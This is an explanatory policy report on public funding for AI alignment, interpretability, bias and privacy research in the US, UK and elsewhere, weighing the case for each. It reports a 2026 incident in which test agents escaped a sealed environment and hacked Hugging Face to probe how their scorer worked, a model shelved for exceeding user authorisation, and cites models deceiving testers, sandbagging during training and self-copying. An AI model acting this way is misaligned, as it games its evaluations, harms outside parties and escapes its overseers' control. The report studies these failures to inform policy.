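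The 2026 column shows only what the president requested, which is a third less than the 2025 figure. The National Science and Technology Council notes that actual spending in areas like this tends to exceed requests, and Congress was much more generous than the president in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, Congress gave all five agencies covered there more than he had requested.

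Even the totals for past years seem to be partly estimates. AI work in other programmes at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, accounts for $980 million of the 2024 total, a quarter of all reported federal AI research. NIH counted 40.3% of its data-management research as AI in 2024, in 2025 and in its request for 2026, and the ratios in its other categories are similarly constant. NIH officials seem to have applied fixed percentages instead of adding up projects.

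None of these headings matches any of the four fields. The description of AI research lists interpretability under "security and resilience", next to "controllability" and "steerability", which are close to alignment. Most privacy research falls under a separate heading for cybersecurity and privacy, worth $746 million in 2024, but that sum also pays for protecting networks from hackers. Differential privacy appears under data management, and fairness has no heading.

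Funding for core AI research at NIST, which houses the US CAISI, is steadier, at $42 million in 2024, $47 million in 2025 and $48 million in the 2026 request. This isn't a safety budget either, because NIST also works on standards and measurement for many ordinary uses of AI.

### The NSF's budget in 2025 and 2026

For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the Trump administration asked for $3.9 billion for the whole NSF, a cut of $4.9 billion. It wanted to keep funding for AI and quantum research at current levels, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Congress instead approved $8.75 billion, 3% less than the year before, according to the Association of American Universities.

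The size of that small cut depends on which 2025 budget it is measured against. Axios' figures imply a 2025 budget of $8.8 billion, while a 3% cut implies about $9.0 billion. The difference is probably $234 million for research equipment and construction, which Congress had labelled as emergency money. Trump cancelled that money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The 2026 cut was less than 1% of the budget that remained.

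A budget passed by Congress also has to reach researchers. APS News (2026) found in April that every NSF directorate was making fewer awards than in previous years. The agency was behind even 2025, when it cancelled thousands of grants. The number of new awards and competitive renewals, which go through full peer review, was particularly low. A team seeking its first interpretability grant could therefore lose out in a year when the agency's budget hardly changed.

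The administration has since tried again to cut the National Science Foundation's budget. The agency's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes $3.96 billion in ordinary funding, which APS News describes as a 54% cut. Another $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker brings the total to $4.86 billion. AI would receive $655.23 million, about a sixth of the ordinary budget and the same amount as in the 2026 request.

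The 2026 request would have raised the NSF's AI funding by 3%, from $635.65 million in 2024 to $655.23 million, but it would also have changed which scientists got the money. The computing directorate's AI funding would have fallen from $342 million to $285 million, while AI funding in biology rose from $20 million to $50 million and in geosciences from $2 million to $24 million. Biologists and geologists mostly use AI as a tool. If the four fields had kept their old shares of the computing directorate's AI money, each would have lost about a sixth of its funding.

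A different official count, in the National Science and Technology Council's tables, instead shows the NSF's AI research funding falling 37%, from $825 million in 2024 to $517 million in the 2026 request. Both counts cover the same agency and years, but they probably define AI research differently, and the NSF warns that its own AI figures may overlap with other topics. A politician could present the president's request as protecting AI research or as cutting it deeply, depending on which count they cite.

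It is also hard to find out what happened to the NSF's programmes for safe and fair AI. FAS estimated that the NSF's dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI were worth about $20 million a year, compared with nearly $800 million for all its AI research. They included Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which focused on the safety of machine-learning systems, and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. The AI chapter of the 2026 request mentions neither programme. It includes support for "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" but nothing on fairness or privacy. The NSF may have closed Safe Learning-Enabled Systems or may not have planned another round. Its direction on fairness is clearer, since it advertises "eliminating woke and weaponized grant programs" on its *FY 2027 Budget Request* page.

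Research in a field can continue after it loses a dedicated programme, because researchers can still apply under general calls. FAS's 10–15% of the computing directorate's AI money would have been $34–51 million at the 2024 level, well above $20 million, so many of these projects probably won their grants that way. Under general calls, however, proposals on safe learning have to compete with every other kind of AI research.

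The National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced new AI funding, mostly for purposes other than safety research. It promised $100 million for a coordinating hub and five AI research institutes working on subjects such as materials discovery and education. It is also putting $75 million into open AI models for science, alongside $77 million from the chip company NVIDIA, according to an NSF bulletin.

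### Programmes by country

No other country seems to have a comparable count of grants by field, so the table lists programmes. "Not found" means the official page gives no total. "Not checked" does not imply low spending; Singapore, Japan and India, for example, all have AI safety institutes.

| Country | Programme | Sum | Years | Which of the four fields it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | All federal AI research | $4.2bn, estimated | 2025 | Interpretability; privacy under other headings |
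| US | NSF's AI funding | $655m, requested | 2026 | Interpretability, as "explainability" |
| US | NSF's dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes | About $20m a year | Around 2023 | Bias mitigation, as "fairness" |
| UK | Alignment Project | £27m, partly private money | First round, 2025–26 | Alignment |
| UK | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m | Whole programme, from 2024 | None by name |
| UK | UK AISI's Challenge Fund | Up to £200,000 a project; total not found | From 2025 | None by name |
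| UK | UK AISI's Systemic Safety Grants | 20 projects; total not found | Closed to applicants | None by name |
| EU | Horizon Europe's topic on bias in AI | Not checked | 2021–22 | Bias mitigation |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute's grants in the Alignment Project | Four projects; total not checked | From 2026 | Alignment |
| Singapore | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
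| Japan | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| China | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| India | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Programmes that name none of the four fields can still pay for work in them. The AI Security Institute wants Challenge Fund projects to strengthen protections against people who manipulate AI systems or bypass their safeguards. That work overlaps with robustness and perhaps with alignment. The institute's Systemic Safety Grants fund research on what happens when AI spreads through financial markets, hospitals and power grids. A privacy or fairness project could fit that description, but an official counting programmes by title would miss it.

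### Why the totals are not comparable

Adding up the sums in this table or ranking countries by them would be misleading, because some are annual and others cover a whole programme. Governments tend to announce the larger, whole-programme figure. If Safeguarded AI runs for five years, its £59 million is about £12 million a year. The NSF's $100 million for five AI institutes and a hub presumably also covers several years, since NITRD's dashboard lists only $69 million in federal spending on all the NSF-led institutes in 2024.

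Institutes such as UK AISI spend much of their money on things other than research grants. UK AISI's extra £120 million, for example, is partly for testing AI systems. Comparing its whole budget with the NSF's grants would therefore greatly overstate how much Britain gives researchers.

Governments also change the labels on research they already fund. In its progress report of July 2024, NITRD presented the growth of all federal AI research since 2018 as a commitment to "safe, trustworthy, transparent, and fair AI". The projects in that report include a DARPA programme to develop AI for air combat, which has little to do with fairness. NITRD now calls its AI working group the "Super Intelligence R&D" group and says that it has coordinated such research since 2018. An analyst who searched the budget for "artificial intelligence" next year could mistake the change of name for a fall in spending.

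New pledges can also include existing funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Scientific American (2026) reports that the money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, whose overall research funding Kratsios expects to fall in 2027. Some of the $5 billion may therefore be existing research under a new heading. The pledge is also for using AI in science, so it doesn't count as spending on any of the four fields.

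Pooled funds can cause double counting. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project would appear twice if an analyst listed it under Canada and also counted the whole fund as British. About a fifth of the fund's money came from OpenAI and is not public spending. Britain probably spends more than the United States on grants that use the word "alignment", but American agencies may be paying for similar work under "robustness" or "controllability", and nobody has sorted those grants since 2022.

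## The case for putting alignment and interpretability first

Many researchers and policy groups want governments to spend far more on learning to control and understand advanced AI systems. They argue that the worst failures could be permanent, that AI is improving faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that companies won't pay for enough of the research themselves. Few of them ask for cuts to work on bias or privacy, but an agency with a fixed budget has to take the money from other work, so in practice they are asking for alignment and interpretability to come first.

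The best-known case for putting alignment and interpretability first is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors include pioneers of modern AI and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. FAS and the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, make the case for interpretability, and UK AISI makes the case for alignment. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in a DSIT press release.

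Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees about the urgency, but in *The Urgency of Interpretability* he asks governments for transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China rather than research grants. He hopes the export controls will give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to understand their models better before building stronger ones.

### A third of the research budget

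Bengio and colleagues asked "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The list includes interpretability and the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, but also methods for reducing bias, tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against people who misuse AI. Because the list is much wider than alignment, a government could meet the target while spending very little on alignment. The list does not include privacy.

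They also describe a third as comparable to what funders spend on making AI more capable. That is true only if capabilities also get about a third and the rest goes to something else, such as applying AI in other sciences.

For public funders the increase would be large. In FAS's count of NSF grants, about 10–15% of AI money went to trustworthy AI, including privacy, so the agency would have to double or triple that share. A third of the US government's estimated $4.2 billion for AI research in 2025 would be $1.4 billion. The paper gives no calculation to support a third instead of a fifth or a half, so the number is best taken as an indication of scale.

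### Severe failures and slow understanding

Bengio and colleagues worry about AI systems that nobody can withdraw. An employer that discovers bias in a hiring tool can stop using it and compensate the applicants, but a capable system with the wrong goal might copy itself to servers around the world, as computer worms already do, or plant weaknesses in the software that runs banks and power grids. People could also lose control even if no system does this. If AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than staff do, companies and armies that insist on human checks may fall behind those that drop them, until very few checks are left.

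If a failure can't be reversed, the research to prevent it has to be done beforehand. Supporters of putting alignment and interpretability first therefore think preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. They also expect these problems to persist as models grow, because training a bigger model does not by itself make it easier to oversee.

The case also rests on the claim that AI capabilities are growing faster than researchers' understanding of them. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues reported that spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. Together, those rates imply about ten times as much effective computing each year. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, 2026),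 the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and counts length in the time a skilled person would need. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

Understanding of AI models has advanced more slowly than their capabilities. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose faults within five to ten years, but thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features", or patterns of internal activity that match a recognisable concept, in one medium-sized model. He guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more, so they may have found about 3% at most. UK AISI's alignment team writes that no known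 technical safeguard is reliable past artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work.

"Faster than understanding" is still partly a judgement, because nobody has a doubling time for understanding to compare with METR's figure. Counting features is a poor substitute, since a researcher could identify a billion of them and still not know why a model lied.

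Short timelines also complicate the case for government funding, because a US budget process that began in July 2026 may not put researchers to work until late 2028, after the dates that worried Amodei. If he was right about those dates, money that agencies can redirect now is worth much more than a large programme later. Ordinary grants can still help if powerful AI takes another decade.

### Why companies would pay too little

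The Institute for Progress supports public funding even though companies spend vastly more on AI than governments do, because it thinks what the money buys matters more than the total. Private money has produced huge gains in what models can do without equivalent gains in interpretability or security. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, an article by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, blames this gap on competition between companies, personal rivalry among their executives, uncertain returns and geopolitical pressure.

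The economic argument is that much of this research is a public good. For example, a $10 million project might produce a published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers. Five companies would each gain $4 million from the method, and the rest of the public would gain $50 million by avoiding accidents.

| | Gain | Result of paying the full $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One company | $4 million | Loses $6 million |
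| All five companies together | $20 million | Gain $10 million |
| Companies and public together | $70 million | Gain $60 million |

No company will fund the project alone, although it is worth seven times its cost. If the government funds it, the country will be $60 million better off.

Supporters tend to skip the complication in the middle row. The five companies could split the bill at $2 million each and all come out ahead, but each would do better by staying out while the others pay. If one leaves, the other four pay $2.5 million each and still gain, while the fifth gets the method for nothing. If three leave, the remaining two would have to pay $5 million each for something worth $4 million to each of them, so the project would not go ahead. A government might therefore get the same research for less by organising the companies, or by offering $6.5 million to any company that adds $3.5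 million.

The argument for public funding fails when alignment helps a company sell its product. If banks will only buy a model whose decisions they can explain, and one company expects to earn $12 million from them, it will pay for the $10 million of research itself. A public grant would then save the company money without adding any research.

Supporters of alignment and interpretability research argue that it has commercial value. Amodei points out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain, and says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" over its competitors. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, predict that the companies that make AI understandable will dominate the industry. DSIT promoted the Alignment Project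 partly by claiming that solving alignment would remove a barrier to adoption. These claims make the research sound attractive to politicians, but research needs less public funding the more commercially valuable it is.

Companies will probably pay to fix the failures that their customers notice. A bank cares why a model refused a loan, but has less reason to care whether the model might one day harm strangers, or behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. A company that develops a good method may also keep it secret, which leaves its competitors' models unsafe. So the public-good argument is strongest for openly published research on rare and severe failures, and fairly weak for "alignment" in general.

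### Interpretability as a help to every other aim

Supporters also say that interpretability would matter "no matter what your concerns about current or future AI systems might be", as Watney (2023) told Congress in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest*. It could help trace the causes of bias, and it could help someone worried about sabotage find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Developers now discover jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, by trying them one at a time. Amodei thinks that looking inside the model might let developers block them systematically.

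This is a good reason to fund interpretability, but it doesn't show that interpretability is the cheapest way to reach each of those aims. An auditor can calculate the four-fifths ratio in an afternoon without examining the model's internals, and differential privacy works whether or not anyone understands the model. Watney seems to accept this, since he listed privacy-preserving methods as a separate priority, along with defensive cybersecurity and better benchmarks.

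### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how good the models were at hacking. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the models attacked for several days, without direction from OpenAI, to get the answers to the test. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at working out how the scorer operated. About 700 of some 1,200 agents, or running copies of the models, took part.

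On either account, this looks like the same kind of alignment failure as the sorting program with the stored answers. The agents targeted the scoring instead of just doing the task. Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses that OpenAI never programmed them to do this, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. It concludes that Congress should fund "assurance" research, which covers interpretability, alignment and resistance to attack. Fist and colleagues cite incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI as evidence that developers already struggle to monitor and control new models.

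The breach also fits the public-good argument, because much of the harm fell on another company. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI did not have to consider Hugging Face's losses when deciding how much to spend on preventing such an attack, except to the extent that it feared lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

The breach's implications for research priorities are less clear. The models were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI had every reason to expect hacking, and a better-sealed test environment might have stopped them. That kind of protection is ordinary computer security, which a company can buy today. Americans for Responsible Innovation responds that alignment could keep a model from attempting an attack even when the defences around it are flawed. This is a fair reason to want both alignment and security, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide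 its money between them. The attack was also far less serious than the permanent loss of control that Bengio and colleagues fear.

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Supporters of public funding can argue that the science must be immature if one of the best-resourced companies in the world still can't make its newest model follow instructions reliably.

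But the delay also gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to do the research itself, because it had paid to develop a product that it couldn't sell until it fixed the model's behavior. Its private gain from solving this problem might be far more than the $4 million in the earlier example. The Hugging Face breach is therefore the better argument for public funding, and the shelved release mainly shows that alignment is hard.

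### Proposals for funding interpretability

The proposals vary considerably in size. The Institute for Progress wants a "grand challenge" as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, the public effort that mapped human DNA. Researchers would try to map how today's models process information. Defence and intelligence agencies would specify what they need an interpretability tool to do, then offer prizes or promise to buy any tool that does it.

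Under an advance market commitment, the government might, for example, promise to buy a tool that finds 95% of the backdoors planted in a set of test models and raises a false alarm on fewer than 1% of clean ones. If nobody succeeds, it pays nothing. The drawback is that teams have to find money for salaries in the meantime, which is easier for a company than for a university laboratory.

FAS would add tax credits for companies that do or use interpretability research, and agreements under which government experts attack AI systems to find weaknesses and interpretability researchers try to repair them. It also wants agencies to favour more interpretable models when they buy AI. If an opaque model costs $9 million and a more interpretable one costs $10 million, an agency that values the risk of not understanding the opaque model at $2 million would choose the interpretable one. To do this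 fairly, officials need a way to rank models by interpretability, which FAS admits they don't have yet. Prizes and purchase commitments are also held back by the lack of such a measure. It would probably make sense to fund ordinary grants and better measures of interpretability first.

Bau and colleagues ask for lasting support for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets outside researchers run experiments on a model's internal calculations without copying its parameters. They also want a standards group at NIST and computers reserved for interpretability research. Bau directs the Fabric, so he stands to benefit from the first request, though he also knows better than most what such research needs. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) similarly asks that the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme that gives researchers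 computing time, prioritize explainability. The paper reports that $30 million of federal money for the scheme's pilot attracted large contributions from companies, including $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, is much more modest. Senators Hassan and Banks introduced it in December 2025. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security run prize competitions for interpretability and for resistance to attack. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill would authorise $10 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2030, or $2 million a year for both competitions combined. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the bill a first step.

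Support for a larger effort extends beyond AI safety groups. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that the interpretability measures in the AI Action Plan lacked "the urgency and scale this issue demands". Kathleen Fisher, then director of a DARPA office, said in a statement for the Institute for Progress' *The Launch Sequence* that research on making AI models' guardrails trustworthy "must go much faster". Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for US CAISI, though this would strengthen a government institute and not necessarily fund outside research.

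### Objections and replies

Many people think the risks are too speculative to justify taking money from work on harms that are already happening. Supporters concede part of this. Amodei calls the arguments that AI will learn to deceive people and seek power "vague", and says he can sympathise with both those who find them compelling and those who find them laughable. He adds that evidence is hard to collect because researchers can't look inside a model and catch it planning to deceive them. That may be true, but people could use the same reasoning to defend a belief in almost any hidden danger.

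A better reply is to fund research that would be worth having even if the extreme risks never appear. Fist and colleagues apply this test to their own policy proposals because they consider the risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. A tool that finds backdoors or explains a mortgage decision passes easily. Theoretical work on supervising systems far more intelligent than people does less well, since it may have few uses if such systems never arrive. The objection therefore weakens the case for some alignment research more than the case for interpretability. It is also somewhat weaker after 2026, when agents attacked a real company, although that attack is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

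Others object that "alignment" is too vague to fund. An official can check whether a vaccine works, but it is hard to say what a finished solution to alignment would look like. UK AISI responds by starting from a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. Its researchers sketch the argument, look for the steps that nobody can yet support, and turn those gaps into narrower problems for specialists.

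*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) gives examples from the institute's work. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. The safety case might claim that the judge will reach the truth. This depends on honest arguments being easier to defend than dishonest ones, which theorists can try to prove under stated assumptions and other researchers can test on real models. Another example is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training so that training can't change it. A team can work on either problem without settling what alignment means in general.

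UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* takes the same approach to measurement. It calls for tests of how well people can oversee AI on tasks that are too long, expensive or specialised for them to check directly. An official can judge whether a team has built such a test. This largely answers the objection, but the original argument could still have an unnoticed gap. Researchers might then solve every problem on the list and find that the system is still unsafe because of a problem the list omitted.

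Bengio and colleagues think more money would probably still buy progress for now, even though the field has few researchers. Many of these problems have received little work, so more effort may still find fairly easy gains. The remaining worry is that if 50 good teams exist and the budget doubles, each team may simply get twice as much, and the second half of the money will achieve less than the first. Bengio and colleagues also admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

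UK AISI plans to avoid the shortage by paying experts in other subjects, such as theoretical computer science, to work on the narrower problems it identifies in its safety cases. The many applications to the Alignment Project suggest that plenty of people are willing to do the work, but not all of them will be able to. Newcomers also need time to learn the subject and experienced people to advise them.

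A government that raised the share to one-third in a single year would therefore probably waste some of the money. Raising it over several years would give new teams time to form, but supporters who expect powerful AI very soon think that would take too long. Computing time and shared facilities like the Fabric can expand faster than the supply of experts, so they may be the most useful things to buy first.

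## The case for putting bias and privacy first

Other researchers want governments to start with the harm that AI systems are already doing. The best known include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; the linguist Emily Bender; and Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems. Civil-rights groups make a similar argument about discrimination, and European data-protection authorities make one about personal records.

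In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and two co-authors warned that language models trained on huge, poorly documented collections of web text would absorb the prejudices in it. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and companies choose to do. They thought that talk of powerful future minds let those companies escape blame. Raji and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that officials tend to assume AI products work, although many fail at the task they were sold for.

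These researchers mostly ask for regulation, audits and documentation rather than grants, but their argument also applies to research budgets. Officials can measure a harm that is already happening, pay for work to reduce it, and check whether it fell. They can't check in the same way whether research on controlling systems that don't exist yet has worked.

### Evidence from hiring, care and benefits

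Bias is easy to measure in hiring because a researcher can submit the same résumé under different names. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, An, Huang, Lin and Tai gave five language models about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied details. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similar white men. They estimated that such gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. If 10,000 Black men applied to a large employer, a two-point drop would mean 200 fewer of them were hired.

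The result for women runs against the assumption that AI always disadvantages the groups that employers used to disadvantage. It is a good argument for measuring bias, since nobody could have safely guessed the direction. The study tested models rather than real employers, so it shows what would happen if a company relied on the models' scores.

The people harmed by biased software are usually not its customers. An employer buys the screening software, and a rejected applicant can't switch to a different supplier. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective lawsuit that accuses the software company Workday of age discrimination, but did not decide whether its software discriminates. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so bias in a single supplier's product could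 affect a very large number of people.

Lawsuits give companies some reason to fix bias, which weakens the claim that they will neglect it. But plaintiffs need evidence, and companies are reluctant to publish evidence against themselves. Gebru, for example, left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, which managers had told her to withdraw or take her name off. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

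Governments also use these systems on their own citizens, whom they owe equal treatment. English councils have begun using language models to summarise social workers' notes. In a 2025 study, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the real case notes of 617 people receiving care, swapped the sex of the person described, and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma model described men's physical and mental health problems more often and more seriously than women's, although the notes were otherwise identical. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council that used a biased model might give women less care, and neither the council nor the women would be likely to notice. This kind of test is probably the best case for public funding, because it is cheap, its results are useful to every council, and no company had an obvious reason to run it.

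Governments also owe people confidentiality, and a single system can both discriminate and breach privacy. The Dutch tax authority used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator in an automated system for detecting suspicious childcare benefit claims. It had also kept records of about 1.4 million people's dual nationality when it should have deleted those records. The Dutch data-protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

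One argument for funding privacy research is that it lets researchers study data that would otherwise be too sensitive to share. During the pandemic, the British project OpenSAFELY let researchers analyze the medical records of 17 million adults in England without releasing the records. Researchers wrote their analysis programs using dummy data, the programs ran where the real records were stored, and only summary results came out. The first study linked nearly 11,000 deaths from COVID-19 to patients' age, sex, ethnicity and illnesses. Few patients or doctors would have agreed to send the records to dozens of universities. Large technology companies already pay for privacy methods that suit their own products, so public money probably adds the most when it makes public-sector data like this available for research.

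### Programmes for fairness and privacy

The main American programme for bias research was Fairness in AI, which the NSF ran with Amazon from 2019. According to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*, the first two rounds funded 21 grants and the third funded another 13, worth up to $9.5 million. A University of Illinois team set out to build tests of whether speech recognition works for people with regional accents or severe disabilities. A team at Bowling Green State University studied the scores that juvenile courts use to predict whether a young person will reoffend. It planned to explain the scores to the people affected and check whether the scores were as accurate for girls as for boys.

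Amazon paid part of the cost but had no say in choosing the winners. In its call for the third round, the NSF (2021) set a minimum budget of $600,000 per project, yet Amazon Science lists several awards at $392,993. The difference is probably Amazon's contribution, which the NSF leaves out of its published figures, according to its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. If those projects met the minimum, Amazon paid at least a third of their cost.

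That made the public budget go further, but public money may not have been needed for every project. Amazon sells a voice assistant and gains directly if speech recognition improves, so it might have paid for the Illinois project itself. A company probably wouldn't have paid for the study of juvenile courts.

The NSF's call advised researchers working mainly on differential privacy to apply to its cybersecurity programme instead. This simplified administration, but the two fields can conflict, and neither programme was responsible for studying the conflict.

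In March 2023, the White House published a separate plan for privacy, the *National Strategy to Advance Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics*. It asked agencies to fund basic research, move existing methods into use, train specialists, set rules for responsible use and work with other countries. The NSF followed with a grant programme, Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice, in partnership with Intel, VMware, the Federal Highway Administration and NIST. Highway officials can use such methods because records of people's journeys are valuable for planning roads but also reveal where people live.

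Britain and the United States ran joint prize competitions in 2022 and 2023, worth about $1.6 million, for ways to detect financial crime and forecast epidemics without pooling personal data. Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge offered up to £400,000 for tools against bias, less than a sixtieth of the funding in the Alignment Project's first round. The European Union funded bias research through a dedicated Horizon Europe topic, and has also made privacy methods a legal necessity in medicine. Under its regulation on health data, in force since March 2025, researchers will be able to analyse patients' records only inside secure computing environments, and may take out only anonymous results. Such laws create a demand for privacy research that doesn't depend on yearly grant budgets.

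### When privacy costs small groups more accuracy

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise. Hiding one person takes the same amount of noise in a group of 20 as in a group of 2,000, so the noise distorts the smaller group's figures far more.

Suppose a trusted agency holds applicants' true records and publishes how many people from each group an employer selected. A standard method adds noise to each count, with a typical size of √2/ε people, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is about 1.1, as in the earlier tax survey example, the noise is typically about 1.3 people. This would shift the selection rate by about 0.06 percentage points for a group of 2,000, but by more than six points for a group of 20.

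If the employer selects 60% of a large group and 9 of the 20 people in a small one, the true ratio of the two rates is 0.75. The published ratio could easily be between 0.65 and 0.85. An auditor who uses the four-fifths threshold of 0.8 might then clear an employer whose true ratio is below it.

Training a model under differential privacy causes a similar problem. In each step of ordinary training, every record pushes the model's parameters, and unusual records push hardest because the model does worst on them. The private version caps each record's push and then adds noise to the total. With a cap of 1, a typical record with a push of 1 keeps all its influence, while an unusual record with a push of 5 loses four-fifths of it. If the noise has a typical size of 10, it is only 0.5% of the combined push of 2,000 records pushing the same way, but half the combined push of 20.

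Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that protecting privacy can worsen bias. They trained a model to tell men from women in photographs. It was less accurate on darker-skinned faces even without differential privacy, and training with differential privacy widened the gap.

The US Census Bureau faced this problem with the data that states use to draw electoral districts. After users complained that the trial data was too noisy, it raised the total ε for its 2020 redistricting data from 12.2 to 19.61. This made the figures more accurate but the formal guarantee very weak, since e^ε is over 300 million at that value. The actual protection is probably much better than this worst case, but the bureau can't prove that from ε.

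More research could ease the conflict, for example by finding methods that need less noise or that allocate more of the privacy budget to small groups, but it can't eliminate the conflict. A very accurate statistic about 20 people necessarily reveals more about each of them than one about 2,000 people does. Deciding how much privacy a minority should give up to find out whether it is being treated fairly is as much a political choice as a technical one.

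### The American withdrawal from fairness research

The Trump administration turned against much of the fairness work in 2025. In March, NIST sent a revised agreement to the outside members of its AI safety consortium. In the old version, NIST had encouraged them to look for discrimination by gender, race, age or economic status, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. In the new one, it dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". It told scientists to work on "reducing ideological bias" instead, as The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* reports. That month a House committee also subpoenaed 15 companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, over efforts to "advance equity" in AI, according to The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive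 bias* (2025).

The NSF began cancelling grants on 18 April. DOGE, the government's cost-cutting office, counted 402 grants worth $233 million in the first batch (Miller and Zimmer, *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, 2025). By late May the NSF had cancelled more than 1,700 (AERA, *NSF Continues Grant Terminations*, 2025). Just over half of the cancelled grants had appeared on a list of 3,483 "questionable projects" that Senator Ted Cruz published in 2024 (Education Week, 2025).

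At least one of the first cancellations seems to have come from the Fairness in AI programme. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI could reduce bias in medical information. That closely matches a University of Connecticut project that received $392,994 in the programme's third round.

Bias research in AI was a small part of what the NSF cancelled. *NSF Summary*, from Grant Witness, a project that tracks the cuts, lists 1,043 terminated grants. That total is well below 1,700, perhaps partly because a court ordered the NSF to reinstate some grants that June. The education directorate had 417 of the listed grants, worth $323 million, and the computing directorate had 85, worth $45 million. Only some of the 85 can have been about bias, since the NSF also cancelled computing projects on subjects such as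 deepfakes and censorship. Still, fairness research probably received only about $7 million a year from the computing directorate, so a dozen cancellations would have hurt the field badly.

The administration's main reason is equal treatment. The NSF's statement of priorities (2025) says that efforts to bring more people into science "should not preference some groups at the expense of others". The NSF will still fund research on protected characteristics such as race or disability where they are "intrinsic to the research question", and gives technology for disabled people as an example. A proposal to make speech recognition work for people with disabilities might still be funded. A study of how hiring software treats Black applicants seems less likely to be, because the NSF also says that projects whose impact is limited to such subgroups don't fit its priorities.

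The administration also thinks that attempts to remove bias have made AI less truthful. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says that diversity ideology biases models "at the cost of accuracy". The executive order it describes, signed that July, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. Google's image generator did this in 2024, and it was a failure of bias mitigation. The administration can also fairly say that deciding which differences are "unjustified" involves values on which taxpayers disagree.

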